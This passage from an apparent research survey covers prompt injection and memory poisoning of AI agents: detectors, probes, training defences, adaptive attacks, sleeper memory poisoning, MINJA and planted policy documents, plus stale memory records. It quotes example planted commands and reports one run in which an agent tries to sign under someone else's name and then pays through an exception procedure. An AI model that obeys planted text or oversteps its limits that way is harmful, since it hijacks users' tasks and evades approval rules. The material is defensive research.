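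For the structural tests, Shire and Kim took 333 harmless prompts and 333 injections and changed each in three ways. They wrapped it in JSON, a data format common in tool results, buried it in other text, or gave it a prefix that resembled a system prompt. The main problem they found was false alarms. Across the three formats combined, their own detectors flagged between 78% and 81% of the harmless items. ProtectAI's detector flagged 45%, and another off-the-shelf detector, DeBERTa-PI, flagged all of them. PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard 3, which have broader safety purposes, flagged fewer harmless items (33% and 22%), but they caught fewer than half of the injections in the ordinary test data.

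The harmless prompts in this test were difficult to classify because they came from a larger set about security, system prompts and similar subjects. Shire and Kim's detectors flagged 38–47% of that set in its original format. The new formats seem to have roughly doubled an already high rate of false alarms, and the rates would probably be lower for everyday text.

Shire and Kim tried every threshold for their three detectors and found none that kept $F_1$ at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10% of the security-related prompts from public collections. The lowest rate that DeBERTa-v3 reached was 22.6% on average. In one training run, it confidently misclassified 32% of the whole harmless security set, with scores of at least 0.9.

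When attacks are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. If one message in 1,000 is an injection and a detector wrongly flags 1.3% of harmless messages, it raises about 13 false alarms for each real injection. Shire and Kim calculate that only 7% of their best detector's alarms would be correct at this attack rate.

### Long inputs and long conversations

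Google DeepMind ran into a related problem with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Like the role probes of Ye and colleagues, these probes read a model's internal activity, here that of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They don't look for planted commands, but injection detectors that combine evidence over a long input could fail in similar ways. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained most of the probes without long inputs, because including them made training 22 times as expensive.

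A basic probe scores every token and averages the scores over all $n$ tokens of the input:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the model's internal state at token $j$ and $w$ is a list of learned weights. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 5 and each harmless token scores −1. A request of 100 tokens gets a score of 5 on its own. If someone puts it in front of 899,900 tokens of harmless code, the average is −0.999, almost exactly the score of the code alone.

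Kramár and colleagues therefore changed how the probe combines its scores. The design they chose takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, so harmless text elsewhere no longer dilutes it. The table compares this design with other probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to classify the same inputs.

| Classifier | Missed, short inputs | Missed, long inputs | Missed, multi-turn | False alarms, long inputs |
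|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Learned weights over all tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Learned weights, trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest ten-token stretch | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

Taking the maximum score risks more false alarms on longer inputs, because they have more chances to produce a high score. One probe that used the highest score of any single token caught every long attack but flagged 82% of harmless long inputs.

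The new design did worse on conversations that begin innocently and become harmful over several turns, missing 26% of them even though the training data included multi-turn attacks. A ten-token stretch may be too short to capture an intention that emerges only across messages, although the model's internal state at each token can also reflect earlier tokens.

Besides changing the design and varying the training data, the team combined the probe with an LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system uses the probe's classification when the score is very high or very low and otherwise sends the input to the LLM. The combination sent about 8% of inputs to the LLM and had a lower measured error than either classifier alone, though the error bars were wide. Google has since deployed probes informed by this work.

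### When the task needs the text

A defended model may also avoid a planted command by dropping the text that contains it. This is often harmless in a summary. But suppose an engineer asks the deployment assistant to translate a ticket thread for an incident report. If the assistant leaves out the comment "approve everything from this branch", the report loses its most important evidence. The model would still pass a test that only checks whether it obeyed the comment.

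Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, built 1,168 test items that distinguish the two outcomes. In one, the model must list the universities in a document that contains an inserted question about which state Stanford University is in. A model that obeys the question answers "California", one that treats it as part of the document includes Stanford in the list, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford out. Other items involve counting, translation or editing.

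Security is the share of items in which the model does not answer the planted question. Fidelity is the share in which it does not leave out the planted text. The fidelity measure is lenient, because a refusal or an irrelevant answer doesn't count as leaving out the text. SecAlign raised the security of Llama 3.3 70B from 47.8% to 99.3% but lowered its fidelity from 96.5% to 71.0%. For Llama 3.1 8B, security rose from 50.9% to 99.3% and fidelity fell from 92.3% to 73.9%.

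None of the 48 configurations of models and defences did well on both security and fidelity. Claude Opus 4.6, with no added defence, scored 85.2% on security and 67.7% on fidelity, so the problem is not limited to SecAlign. At the highest level of reasoning before the answer, security rose by 12.6 points on average, while fidelity fell by 0.9 points. Hermon and colleagues conclude that the right balance depends on how much harm a hijacked task does compared with missing text. But one application may need both behaviours. The deployment assistant, for example, has to ignore the ticket comment when it approves releases and preserve it when it translates the thread.

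### More varied examples and explicit reasoning

To reduce false alarms, Shire and Kim trained their detectors on 419 additional harmless prompts that resemble attacks. The DeBERTa-v3 detector's false-alarm rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on other prompts written for the benchmark, but barely changed on security-related prompts from public collections, going from 31.4% to 31.0%. DistilBERT showed a similar pattern, and varying the number of added prompts from 100 to 419 made no systematic difference. The detectors seem to have learned what the benchmark's own harmless prompts look like. Shire and Kim did not test whether training on prompts more like the public ones would help.

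In *Know Thy Enemy*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2026) combined varied training data with explicit reasoning in a method called InstruCoT. They had GPT-4.1 write planted commands that ranged from close to the application's purpose to entirely unrelated, and put them in the user's message, in the data or in both. They then fine-tuned models to list every instruction in the context and decide whether each one conflicts with the system prompt before answering.

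An evaluation of InstruCoT tested four models of seven or eight billion parameters against ten kinds of attack that try to divert a model from its task. On average, the undefended models resisted 12.4% of attacks in the data, and InstruCoT training raised this to 93.4%. Training on InstruCoT's varied examples without its reasoning reached only 60.1%, below Meta SecAlign at 85.9%. For attacks in the user's message, resistance was 91.5% with InstruCoT, 53.5% without the reasoning and 51.0% with Meta SecAlign, whose training examples contained planted commands only in the data field.

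The advantage of reasoning was largest for an attack that leads gradually from the document's topic to the planted command. When the command was in the data, InstruCoT resisted 87.7% of these attacks, compared with 15.1% for the same training without reasoning. Judging each instruction separately may help because these attacks contain no abrupt change in the text for a model to detect.

The test data were only partly new. None of the specific test commands appeared in training, but the training and test data covered the same three types of threat, and all the attack methods came from published work. InstruCoT also adds reasoning to every response, which takes time. Chang and colleagues found no loss of answer quality when they compared its outputs with a reference model's, but that comparison isn't designed to detect dropped text.

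InstruCoT could help the deployment assistant handle the ticket comment, because the comment's order to approve everything conflicts with a system prompt that requires two reviewers. It would help less with two undated rules retrieved from memory if the system prompt mentions neither.

### Staying close to the original model

Defensive training can also make an agent reluctant to follow legitimate instructions in tool results. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) describe an agent asked to change a password. The original model retrieves a verification code through its tools and completes the change. The defended model stops and asks the user for the code, even though it was told to finish the task without help. Dhouib and colleagues suggest this happens because the training repeatedly penalises obeying tool results and rarely rewards acting on useful guidance in them.

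Their method, RAISED, uses the original model as its own teacher. The model writes scenarios in which an agent must act on information from a tool, solves them, and then writes commands to plant in the tool results. A copy of the model, the student, is trained on both the clean and the attacked versions. At each token $i$, the training minimises

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(q_i \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid h_i')\big).$$

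Here $q_i$ is the original model's distribution over next tokens in the clean version, and $p_\theta(\cdot \mid h_i')$ is the student's distribution given a history $h_i'$ that may contain a planted command. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero when they match. In effect, the student learns to continue as if the command weren't there, while the useful parts of the tool result stay in place.

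To measure side effects, Dhouib and colleagues trained models on the same data with different objectives, then gave them 500 harmless questions. The average $D_{\text{KL}}$ from the original model was 0.001 with RAISED's objective, 44 times as large with ordinary fine-tuning, and 29 times as large with direct preference optimisation, the technique behind SecAlign. RAISED therefore changes the model less, though the researchers say this does not prove that the larger changes cause worse performance.

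They then tested agents based on Gemma 4 12B on two public benchmarks. One of them, AgentDyn, is more relevant to the password problem because its third-party content can include instructions the agent needs to follow.

| Defence for Gemma 4 12B | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: harmless tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
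| None | 39.5% | 84.5% | 53.4% | 61.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 16.1% | 84.5% | 37.9% | 60.0% |
| SecAlign++ | 1.1% | 77.3% | 1.0% | 45.6% |
| RAISED | 1.0% | 83.5% | 1.6% | 60.0% |

On AgentDojo, PromptGuard 2 reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack from 64.0% to 42.9%, although the detector looks harmless in the table. With RAISED, the share rose from 64.0% to 80.5%.

SecAlign++ lost little or nothing on five other benchmarks of harmless tool use, and on one of them it scored 66.0% against 61.5% for RAISED. Its losses may therefore be limited to certain kinds of task, such as those where a tool result contains an instruction needed to complete the task. The large loss on AgentDyn fits that explanation.

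RAISED was tested more independently than InstruCoT, because the model wrote its own training scenarios and other researchers had built the benchmarks. But RAISED still trains the model to match the original model's behaviour, including any mistakes, as Dhouib and colleagues acknowledge. If the original deployment assistant applies the lapsed January rule, RAISED does not train it to stop, because nobody planted that rule and it appears in the clean version too.

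### Attackers who adapt

In the tests described above, InstruCoT, RAISED and SecAlign all faced commands or attack methods chosen in advance. A real attacker can use any of these and can also adapt the wording after seeing how a defence responds, so a published attack success rate is at best a minimum for what a determined attacker would achieve. Kramár and colleagues cite Nasr and colleagues (2025) for the conclusion that current training does not make models robust enough, and that substantially reducing the success of adaptive attacks is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

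Their results for Gemini support this concern. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite harmful requests as stories, and checked that the rewritten requests still produced harmful responses. The selected probe missed 42% of the rewritten requests, compared with 8.6% of ordinary short attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% of the rewritten requests. Although the team calls this adaptive red teaming, the final version rewrites each request only once, without feedback from the classifier. An earlier version with repeated feedback was not significantly better.

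RAISED's attack success rate of about 1% is therefore good evidence that it resists the attacks in its benchmarks, but weak evidence that it would resist an attacker who can keep trying. Someone who can post ticket comments and see which releases go out gets feedback on each attempt and can try again.

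## Retrieved and quoted text taken as a command

Even when nobody is attacking it, the deployment assistant can follow a command that nobody wants it to carry out. For example, a company wiki page might include an instruction for new engineers to delete the old test database before they start. An engineer might paste a ticket comment, "approve everything from this branch", and ask the assistant who tends to write such things. A forwarded email might include an instruction for the finance team to release a payment today.

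### Using a sentence and mentioning it

Philosophers distinguish between using an expression and mentioning it. *Kolmogorov Complexity and Information Content* (2017) illustrates this with the sentence "Steve has five letters". The sentence mentions the word "Steve" if it is about the word itself, and uses it if it is about a man who got five letters in the post. It is true on the first reading, but on the second its truth depends on how many letters he received. A reader has to rely on the context to tell which is meant.

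The engineer who pastes the ticket comment is mentioning a command, not using it to give an order. Quotation marks would show this, but people often omit them when pasting. The people who wrote the wiki page and the email do use their commands, but to address someone else. An assistant must therefore determine whether a sentence is a live command, whom it addresses, and whether its writer may give the assistant orders. A role label helps mainly with the writer's authority, and models often go by the text's style instead of the label. *Speaking of Language* (2026) lists models' ability to tell use from mention among its directions for research.

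### How often models act on such text

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) measured this problem early with its SEP benchmark, the test with unrelated instructions that Zverev and colleagues later used for ASIDE. Scores on its 9,160 pairs of instructions and data ranged from 13.3% for Phi-3 to 73.2% for Gemma 2B, so even the best model carried out more than a quarter of the instructions in the data. GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4, and Gemma 2B higher than Gemma 7B. The paper conjectures that larger models and more training data are unlikely to solve the problem. It also notes that its basic test may underrate the models because it used the system and user messages as imperfect stand-ins for instructions and data.

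Few real documents contain an instruction unrelated to the rest of the text. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests models on notes that ordinary work leaves behind, such as an editor's remark that a paragraph needs revising or a leftover request for a certain output format. Each test item has one task, such as translation, and a clearly delimited text containing three such notes. A model passes only if it does the task, acts on none of the notes and gets the format right.

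When the Qwen3 models answered without reasoning first, the pass rate fell from 66.0% for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) to 37.6% for the largest (235 billion). Reasoning made the small and medium-sized standard models worse but helped the three mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

Su and colleagues suggest that larger models look for structure in a text and so treat the notes as directions for handling it. As evidence, they took 131 answers in which the largest model had failed completely and compared their perplexity (how unpredictable a text is to a model) with that of correct answers, using other Qwen3 models. The failed answers had 2.24 times the perplexity of the correct ones for the smallest model, but 1.30 times for the 32-billion-parameter model. However, the failed answers came from a Qwen3 model and the correct ones from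 Gemini 3 Pro, so the ratio may have been lower for larger models because the failed answers were closer to their own style. Some of the scoring is also debatable. If the task is to polish a draft, a note saying that a paragraph needs revising is arguably evidence of what the author wants.

Larger models are sometimes more secure. In tests by Hermon and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 69.3% for security, Sonnet 4.6 scored 81.8%, and the larger Opus 4.6 scored higher still. A developer's training methods probably matter more than the model's size.

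How often models answered the planted question also depended on the task. Across the 48 configurations, they answered it in 37.2% of editing items, 23.7% of translations and 10.7% of items that asked for a list of names. In 20.9% of the editing items, the model both kept the question in the document and answered it, so it treated the same sentence as part of the document and as a request. Moving the question from the start of the document to the middle reduced such answers in editing by 33.2 percentage points, with a reduction in every configuration, presumably because a question in the middle looks more like part of the document.

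### When a tool result should guide the task

An agent could avoid these errors by ignoring every instruction in the data, but it sometimes needs those instructions, as with the release checklist on the wiki. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) describes agents that install software by following commands in setup guides and README files. Such an agent has to follow the guide, but if it runs every command there, it will also run any that an attacker has planted.

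*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) contrasts two policies. Under the first, the agent follows no instructions in text tagged as data. Under the second, the system identifies new instructions in the data and decides which ones the agent should follow. The paper adds that separating instructions from data would probably not be enough, because false data can do harm without containing a command. For example, a ticket that names the wrong branch could cause a deployment assistant to release the wrong code.

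An agent can also give a document too little authority. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Gemma 4 12B had to pay out a research grant. An internal document required two signatures for the payment, which had only one. The agent tried to sign under an authorised person's name, but the tool rejected this, so it reported that the payment was waiting for a signature. After a second prompt to continue, it noted that the exception procedure was for payments the bank had returned, then used it to pay anyway. In the other run, the user stated the same rule, and the model refused to pay through six prompts. A single pair of runs is weak evidence, but it shows why developers can't simply teach models to discount everything in documents.

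Hermon and colleagues calculate when an application should drop a suspicious passage. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the passage is unsafe, $C_{\text{sec}}$ the cost of a hijacked task and $C_{\text{fid}}$ the cost of losing text that the task needed. Keeping the passage costs $\alpha\,C_{\text{sec}}$ on average and dropping it costs $(1-\alpha)\,C_{\text{fid}}$, so dropping it is better when

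$$\alpha > \frac{C_{\text{fid}}}{C_{\text{fid}} + C_{\text{sec}}}.$$

If wrongly approving a release is 99 times as bad as missing a comment, the deployment assistant should drop any passage with more than a 1% chance of being unsafe. For the translated incident report, losing a safe passage might be 99 times as bad as keeping an unsafe one, in which case the threshold would be 99%.

This calculation leaves out the option of keeping the sentence without obeying it, as one would with a sentence that is only mentioned. Hermon and colleagues trained a SecAlign model to prefer that option. On editing tasks, which the training did not include, the model left out the planted text in 16.8% of items, down from 53.5%, and answered the planted question in 0.7%, down from 1.1%. A model can therefore preserve more text without becoming easier to hijack, at least for the kind of question used in the benchmark.

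### Commands planted in web pages and documents

*Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) described deliberately planted commands, or indirect prompt injection. According to *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), the 2023 paper demonstrated working attacks on Bing Chat and GPT-4 and identified harms including data theft and commands that spread themselves. Ahad and colleagues also cite InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark that covered 30 agents and found an attack success rate of 24%.

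Hermon and colleagues adapted 252 of InjecAgent's scenarios to test newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 never called the attacker's tool, but Llama 3.1 8B called it in 26.6% of scenarios and Llama 3.3 70B in 27.8%.

A true success rate of about 1.2% could still produce zero successes in 252 attempts, and that rate would matter for an agent that reads thousands of web pages. The planted commands were also fixed in advance, and the original scenarios had been public since 2024, so developers could have trained on similar ones. In the main benchmark, where the planted text was a harmless question, Sonnet 4.6 answered it in 18.2% of items. The tests differ in several ways, but their results suggest that the model recognises dangerous requests better than it separates instructions from data.

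### What memory adds

An ordinary injection has to work while the harmful text is in the prompt. If the assistant saves the text to memory, the effect can come weeks later, in a conversation about something else. By then the original page is gone, and the stored record may read like one of the user's own preferences. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, call this sleeper memory poisoning. In their scenario, the attacker controls only a document that the user shares with the assistant. The attack succeeds if the system writes the false memory, retrieves it later and acts on it:

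$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{written}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{written}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{retrieved}).$$

The team tested the memory-writing step on 700 pairs of documents and false memories. For the later steps, they put false memories directly into the store so that there would be enough cases to measure even for models that rarely wrote one. The table shows the results for memories meant to change what an agent does, such as where it sends files. The models managed their own memory when writing, while a separate model chose which memories to retrieve.

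| Model | Written | Retrieved, related request | Used once retrieved, related request | Retrieved, unrelated request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% | 15% |

Agents acted on 60–89% of the planted memories they retrieved, according to the paper's abstract and results. The introduction mistakenly gives this range as the retrieval rate, which reached 94–98% when the later request was on a related subject.

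Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved a planted memory, but it acted on most of those it retrieved. Its three rates multiply to about 3.7%, near the bottom of the 3.0–66.0% range that Pulipaka and colleagues report for the full attack on agent actions. When the planted memory was meant to change how an assistant talks, such as a false brand preference, the full attack succeeded in 41.0–73.9% of cases. Both ranges are for related requests. For unrelated ones, success was at most 5% for actions and 1% for conversation.

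### Planting records through ordinary questions

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that needs no document. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose memory all users share. The attacker's questions lead the agent to write a false link between two patients into its reasoning, which the agent then stores as an example of past work. When a doctor asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves the example, imitates it and answers with the second patient's data.

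Dong and colleagues tested agents that handle health records, online shopping and exam questions. On average, 98.2% of the attack queries produced the intended false reasoning, and 76.8% of the victims' later questions triggered it again.

The test conditions favoured the attacker because the memory started empty or with four records, and the ordinary queries that filled it during the test never mentioned the targeted patient or item. When the number of ordinary queries rose from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on one hospital dataset, MIMIC-III, fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. It stayed above 80% on a second medical dataset and in the shopping test.

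Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, started the agent's memory with six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient. The attack's success rate fell from 62% with an empty memory to 6.67% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 52.94% to zero for Llama 3.1 8B. The rates rose to 38% and 27%, respectively, when the attacker made more attempts and the agent retrieved ten records instead of three. They conclude that the attack would be very hard to carry out in a hospital system with millions of records.

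Their evidence doesn't establish this. They tested one pair of patients and used two to four attack queries per attempt, compared with 15 in Dong and colleagues' health-record tests. Their agent also searched its memory by comparing spelling, while Dong and colleagues' agents compared meaning. More importantly, an agent retrieves the records most similar to the question, so millions of records about other people may offer little protection. Genuine records help only if they are similar enough to the question to displace the planted ones, and a patient admitted yesterday may have no such records.

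### A planted policy

The planted text in the study by Ahad and colleagues looks like a company policy. In one example, it says reports should include customer identifiers, which data-protection rules forbid. Someone uploads the document to a shared store, and three agents that prepare reports retrieve it along with genuine policies.

Ahad and colleagues wrote or generated 70 such documents. Of these, 65 got past two safety classifiers, one trained specifically on memory poisoning, and increased the number of violations. In 59 of the 65 cases, the agent cited the planted document as a binding rule in its reasoning before complying.

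The figure of 59 describes how the agent reasons when the attack works, because the team had already selected the 65 documents for having an effect. It also comes from one model, gpt-oss-20b, which the team had also used in generating the documents. With the document in memory, the violation rates of four other models rose by 51 to 64 percentage points, compared with 69 for gpt-oss-20b.

A literal search found the forbidden identifiers in 19.5% of outputs, whereas an LLM judge found them in 87.7%. Ahad and colleagues explain that many outputs convey an identifier without naming it, but the size of the effect still depends heavily on the judge.

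The paper's title refers to what happens after someone notices the violations. The team applied three diagnostic methods to 64 cases. One attributed every case to the model, another attributed half to the model and half to the memory, and the third was inconclusive. A company that trusts the first method will retrain its model and leave the document in place, so the violations will continue.

Ahad and colleagues also argue mathematically that no audit of the model alone can fix this, because a misaligned model with a clean memory could produce the same logs. But an investigator can usually examine the memory too. When the team removed documents one at a time and reran the agents, they found the cause in 21 of 24 usable cases. If the company keeps the agent's reasoning, that would often point to the document as well.

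### Reports from outside the laboratory

Ahad and colleagues report that Microsoft's Defender security team found 31 companies in 14 industries planting text in the memory of AI assistants over a 60-day period. Pulipaka and colleagues describe such activity as planting recommendations, which suggests a commercial motive. Later in the same paper, Ahad and colleagues contradict their first account by describing the 31 as organisations stuck in a cycle of retraining. The figure is a count of companies that tried to plant text, and doesn't measure how often an assistant stored the text or acted on it.

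There is also evidence that deployed products are vulnerable. Ahad and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let planted text past a classifier and was rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity. They also report that Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found persistent injection in agents on Amazon's Bedrock platform. Pulipaka and colleagues tried their attack by hand on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and each assistant stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. They picked attacks that had already worked in their experiments, so the test confirms that the products are vulnerable but doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed.

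### Unfamiliar input or missing information

*Hidden in Memory* provides the clearest evidence of a generalisation failure. Pulipaka and colleagues tested two kinds of planted text with the same documents and false memories. The first, from earlier work, posed as a user review and made GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 store false preferences in only 3.0% and 4.2% of cases. The second, which one LLM repeatedly revised while another criticised its failures, raised the rates to 99.4% and 99.8%. Both kinds arrived inside a document, so the models had the same information about where the text came from, but their behaviour changed with the wording.

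The setup around the model also affects whether it stores false memories. GPT-5.5 stored nearly all of them when its prompt and memory tool imitated ChatGPT's, but fewer when they imitated Claude's or Gemini's. The setups differ in how they present documents and where they mark the boundary between trusted and untrusted text, and a developer can change both without retraining the model.

The workplace notes in Su and colleagues' tests are a familiar kind of text, but models may have had little practice ignoring them. The team trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 examples that put the task and the text in one message. Its pass rate then rose from 54.0% to 66.0% in that format, and from 60.0% to 75.5% when the task was in the system message, a format the new training did not include. These gains are consistent with a gap in the original training, although the notes in the new examples came from the same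 process as those in the test.

More varied training would help less against the planted policy. Agents that prepare reports are supposed to follow company policies, and the store described by Ahad and colleagues keeps no record of who uploaded a document. Unless the agents' other instructions state the ban on identifiers, even a model that generalised perfectly would probably follow the planted policy. It would probably also follow a command planted in an installation guide if the command looked like an ordinary setup step, because it comes from the same file as the real steps.

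MINJA falls in between. The agent is designed to imitate stored examples, so following one isn't a response to unfamiliar input. But when an example answers a question about one patient with another patient's number, the mismatch is visible, and a careful agent could stop and ask. The agent would be more likely to catch the error if the store also recorded that the link between the two patients came from another user's question, not from the hospital's database.

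## Records that were true when they were stored

The January rule in the deployment example was correct when the assistant stored it but became obsolete through concept shift. A defence against planted commands would not detect it, because the source is honest and the wording is ordinary.

Suppose a record $r$ holds from time $s_r$ until time $e_r$, and a question concerns time $\tau$. The record applies to the question if

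$$s_r \le \tau < e_r.$$

Database designers call this period the record's valid time and distinguish it from transaction time, which is when the database recorded the fact. *Temporal Validity on Real Software Histories* (2026) applies this distinction to coding assistants' memory. If the head of engineering announces on 10 March that the two-reviewer rule took effect on 3 March, a release on 5 March with one approval broke the rule. The transaction time shows that the assistant could not have known about the rule when the release happened.

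### How a record becomes obsolete

A new rule may name the one it replaces, as in "From today, production releases need two reviewers instead of one". The software then only has to find the old rule's record and mark it as replaced.

The March message might instead read "Production releases need two reviewers". This is a silent contradiction, so someone has to notice that both rules cover the same releases and cannot both apply.

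Implicit invalidation is harder to notice. Suppose the store also holds the record "Priya signs off payment releases", and in April a colleague posts "Priya's farewell lunch is on Friday". The post mentions neither releases nor approvals, but once Priya has left, the record is obsolete. The assistant can infer this only if it knows that people who leave a company can no longer approve its releases.

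### Why similarity search returns the old version

A typical memory store converts the question and each record into lists of numbers, $q$ and $r$, and ranks the records by

$$\text{sim}(q, r) = \frac{q \cdot r}{\|q\|\,\|r\|}.$$

The similarity score measures how alike the two texts are. It doesn't account for a record's date or whether the record is still in force, so the old version of a rule can score higher than the new one. If the engineer asks "Can I release the payment fix with one approval?", the January record "One approval is enough for a release" matches her wording better than the newer "Two reviewers must sign off". Writing the date into each record doesn't solve the problem, because the score rises when a date matches the question, not when it is more recent.

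Technical documentation should be an easier case, because a question can name the version it concerns. For *VersionRAG*, Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst (2025) wrote 100 questions about 34 files of documentation and release notes for three software projects. When one question asked how stable a certain function is in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, conventional retrieval returned conflicting passages from three versions.

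With DeepSeek-R1 70B writing the answers, conventional retrieval answered 58% of the 100 questions correctly. A variant that searches a graph of the things named in the documents reached 64%, and the team's method reached 90%. However, 40 of the questions don't depend on the version. The paper's breakdown implies that conventional retrieval got 35 of those 40 right but only 23 of the 60 that do (38%). The team's method got 36 of the 40 and 54 of the 60, so nearly all of its advantage over conventional retrieval comes from the version-sensitive questions. Some of these ask which versions exist or when a function disappeared, so they test more than the choice between old and new text.

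The VersionRAG software puts the versions of each document in order and records what changed from one to the next. An LLM works out which version a question concerns, and the search can then be limited to that version. This depends on a capable model. With Llama 3 8B, the method scored 55%, against 47% for conventional retrieval. It also depends on version markers in the documents, which messages in a company's chat don't have. The engineer means whichever rule is in force now, but her question doesn't name a version.

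### When both versions reach the model

Even if retrieval finds the current record, the model may still use the old one. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* with numbered statements from MemoryAgentBench, a public benchmark. They explained in the prompt that a higher number means a newer statement, which replaces any older one that conflicts with it.

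Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B each answered 74 questions that had an old and a new answer, with two different prompts of four statements each. One prompt contained the current statement and three unrelated ones. The other replaced one of the unrelated statements with the obsolete one. This change reduced accuracy from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 cases where a model's answer went from right to wrong, the model gave the obsolete answer.

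The prompt contained everything needed to choose correctly, so these are failures of the model. But the old answers were often true in the real world, and the new ones were invented. For example, one statement gives Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one gives Thomas Kyd. A model may answer "Beaumarchais" because it learned that fact in training. It would not have learned a company's old review rule that way, so the effect could be smaller for such rules. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest testing with unfamiliar names.

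When a new value simply replaces an old one, software can select the newer value instead of leaving the choice to the model. On MemoryAgentBench's single-fact questions, *TEPA* (2026) reports 89% accuracy for a store that keeps only the latest value of each fact and 58% for one that keeps every version. In *MoM* (2026), a model judges whether two retrieved passages give different values for the same thing, and if they do, the software drops the one with the earlier date.

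*LongMemEval* (2024) tests such updates in chat histories. Each history in its standard version has about 50 sessions, or 115,000 tokens, according to *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025). Of the benchmark's 500 questions, 78 concern facts that changed. In the comparison published by *MemReader* (2026), the paper's own system was the most accurate on these questions, ahead of the memory systems Memobase (89.7%), Zep (74.4%), Mem0 (66.7%) and MIRIX (52.6%).

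LongMemEval counts an answer as correct even if it repeats the old value alongside the new one, according to the judging instructions reproduced in *From Retrieval to Reconstruction* (2026). This leniency is reasonable for a chat assistant, but an agent that has to either release the fix or refuse can't do both. *ATANT v1.1* (2026) objects that the benchmark doesn't score whether a system can tell current facts from past ones.

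### Changes that nobody announces

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built a benchmark for implicit invalidation. Each scenario has an old message $m_o$ that supports a belief $v_o(a)$ about some attribute $a$ of the user, such as where they live. A later message $m_n$ makes the belief false, given general world knowledge $\mathcal{K}$:

$$m_n \models_{\mathcal{K}} \neg v_o(a).$$

Messages after $m_o$ must not state outright that the belief is out of date. In Type I scenarios, the old and new messages concern the same attribute. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In Type II scenarios, the new message concerns a different attribute that affects the old one, as when a user who cycles to work every day breaks a leg.

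An LLM wrote the old message about an everyday topic, and another model call wrote a later message to invalidate the first without mentioning it. An LLM judge rejected pairs that were implausible, compatible or too obvious. The team then expanded both messages into conversations and placed them in order among unrelated ones, in histories of up to 150,000 tokens. Human experts reviewed all 400 scenarios.

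Each scenario has three questions, which the models answered in separate calls. One asks directly whether the old belief still holds ("does the user still commute by cycling?"). Another assumes it does, by asking for a bike maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The last asks for practical help that depends on the user's current situation, such as a commute plan for the week. Each pair of figures in the table gives Type I and then Type II.

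| System | Recognises the change | Rejects the false premise | Adapts its advice | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% / 69.0% | 30.0% / 14.0% | 71.0% / 55.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0% / 42.0% | 4.0% / 3.5% | 39.0% / 23.0% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.0% / 25.0% | 1.5% / 1.5% | 42.0% / 23.5% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% / 9.0% | 2.0% / 2.0% | 29.0% / 17.0% | 15.7% |
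| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.0% / 21.5% | 1.0% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 7.5% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 20.5% / 9.0% | 1.5% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 6.5% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0% / 9.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 11.0% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10.5% / 5.5% | 1.5% / 5.0% | 8.0% / 2.5% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.5% / 6.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 3.0% / 0.0% | 2.6% |
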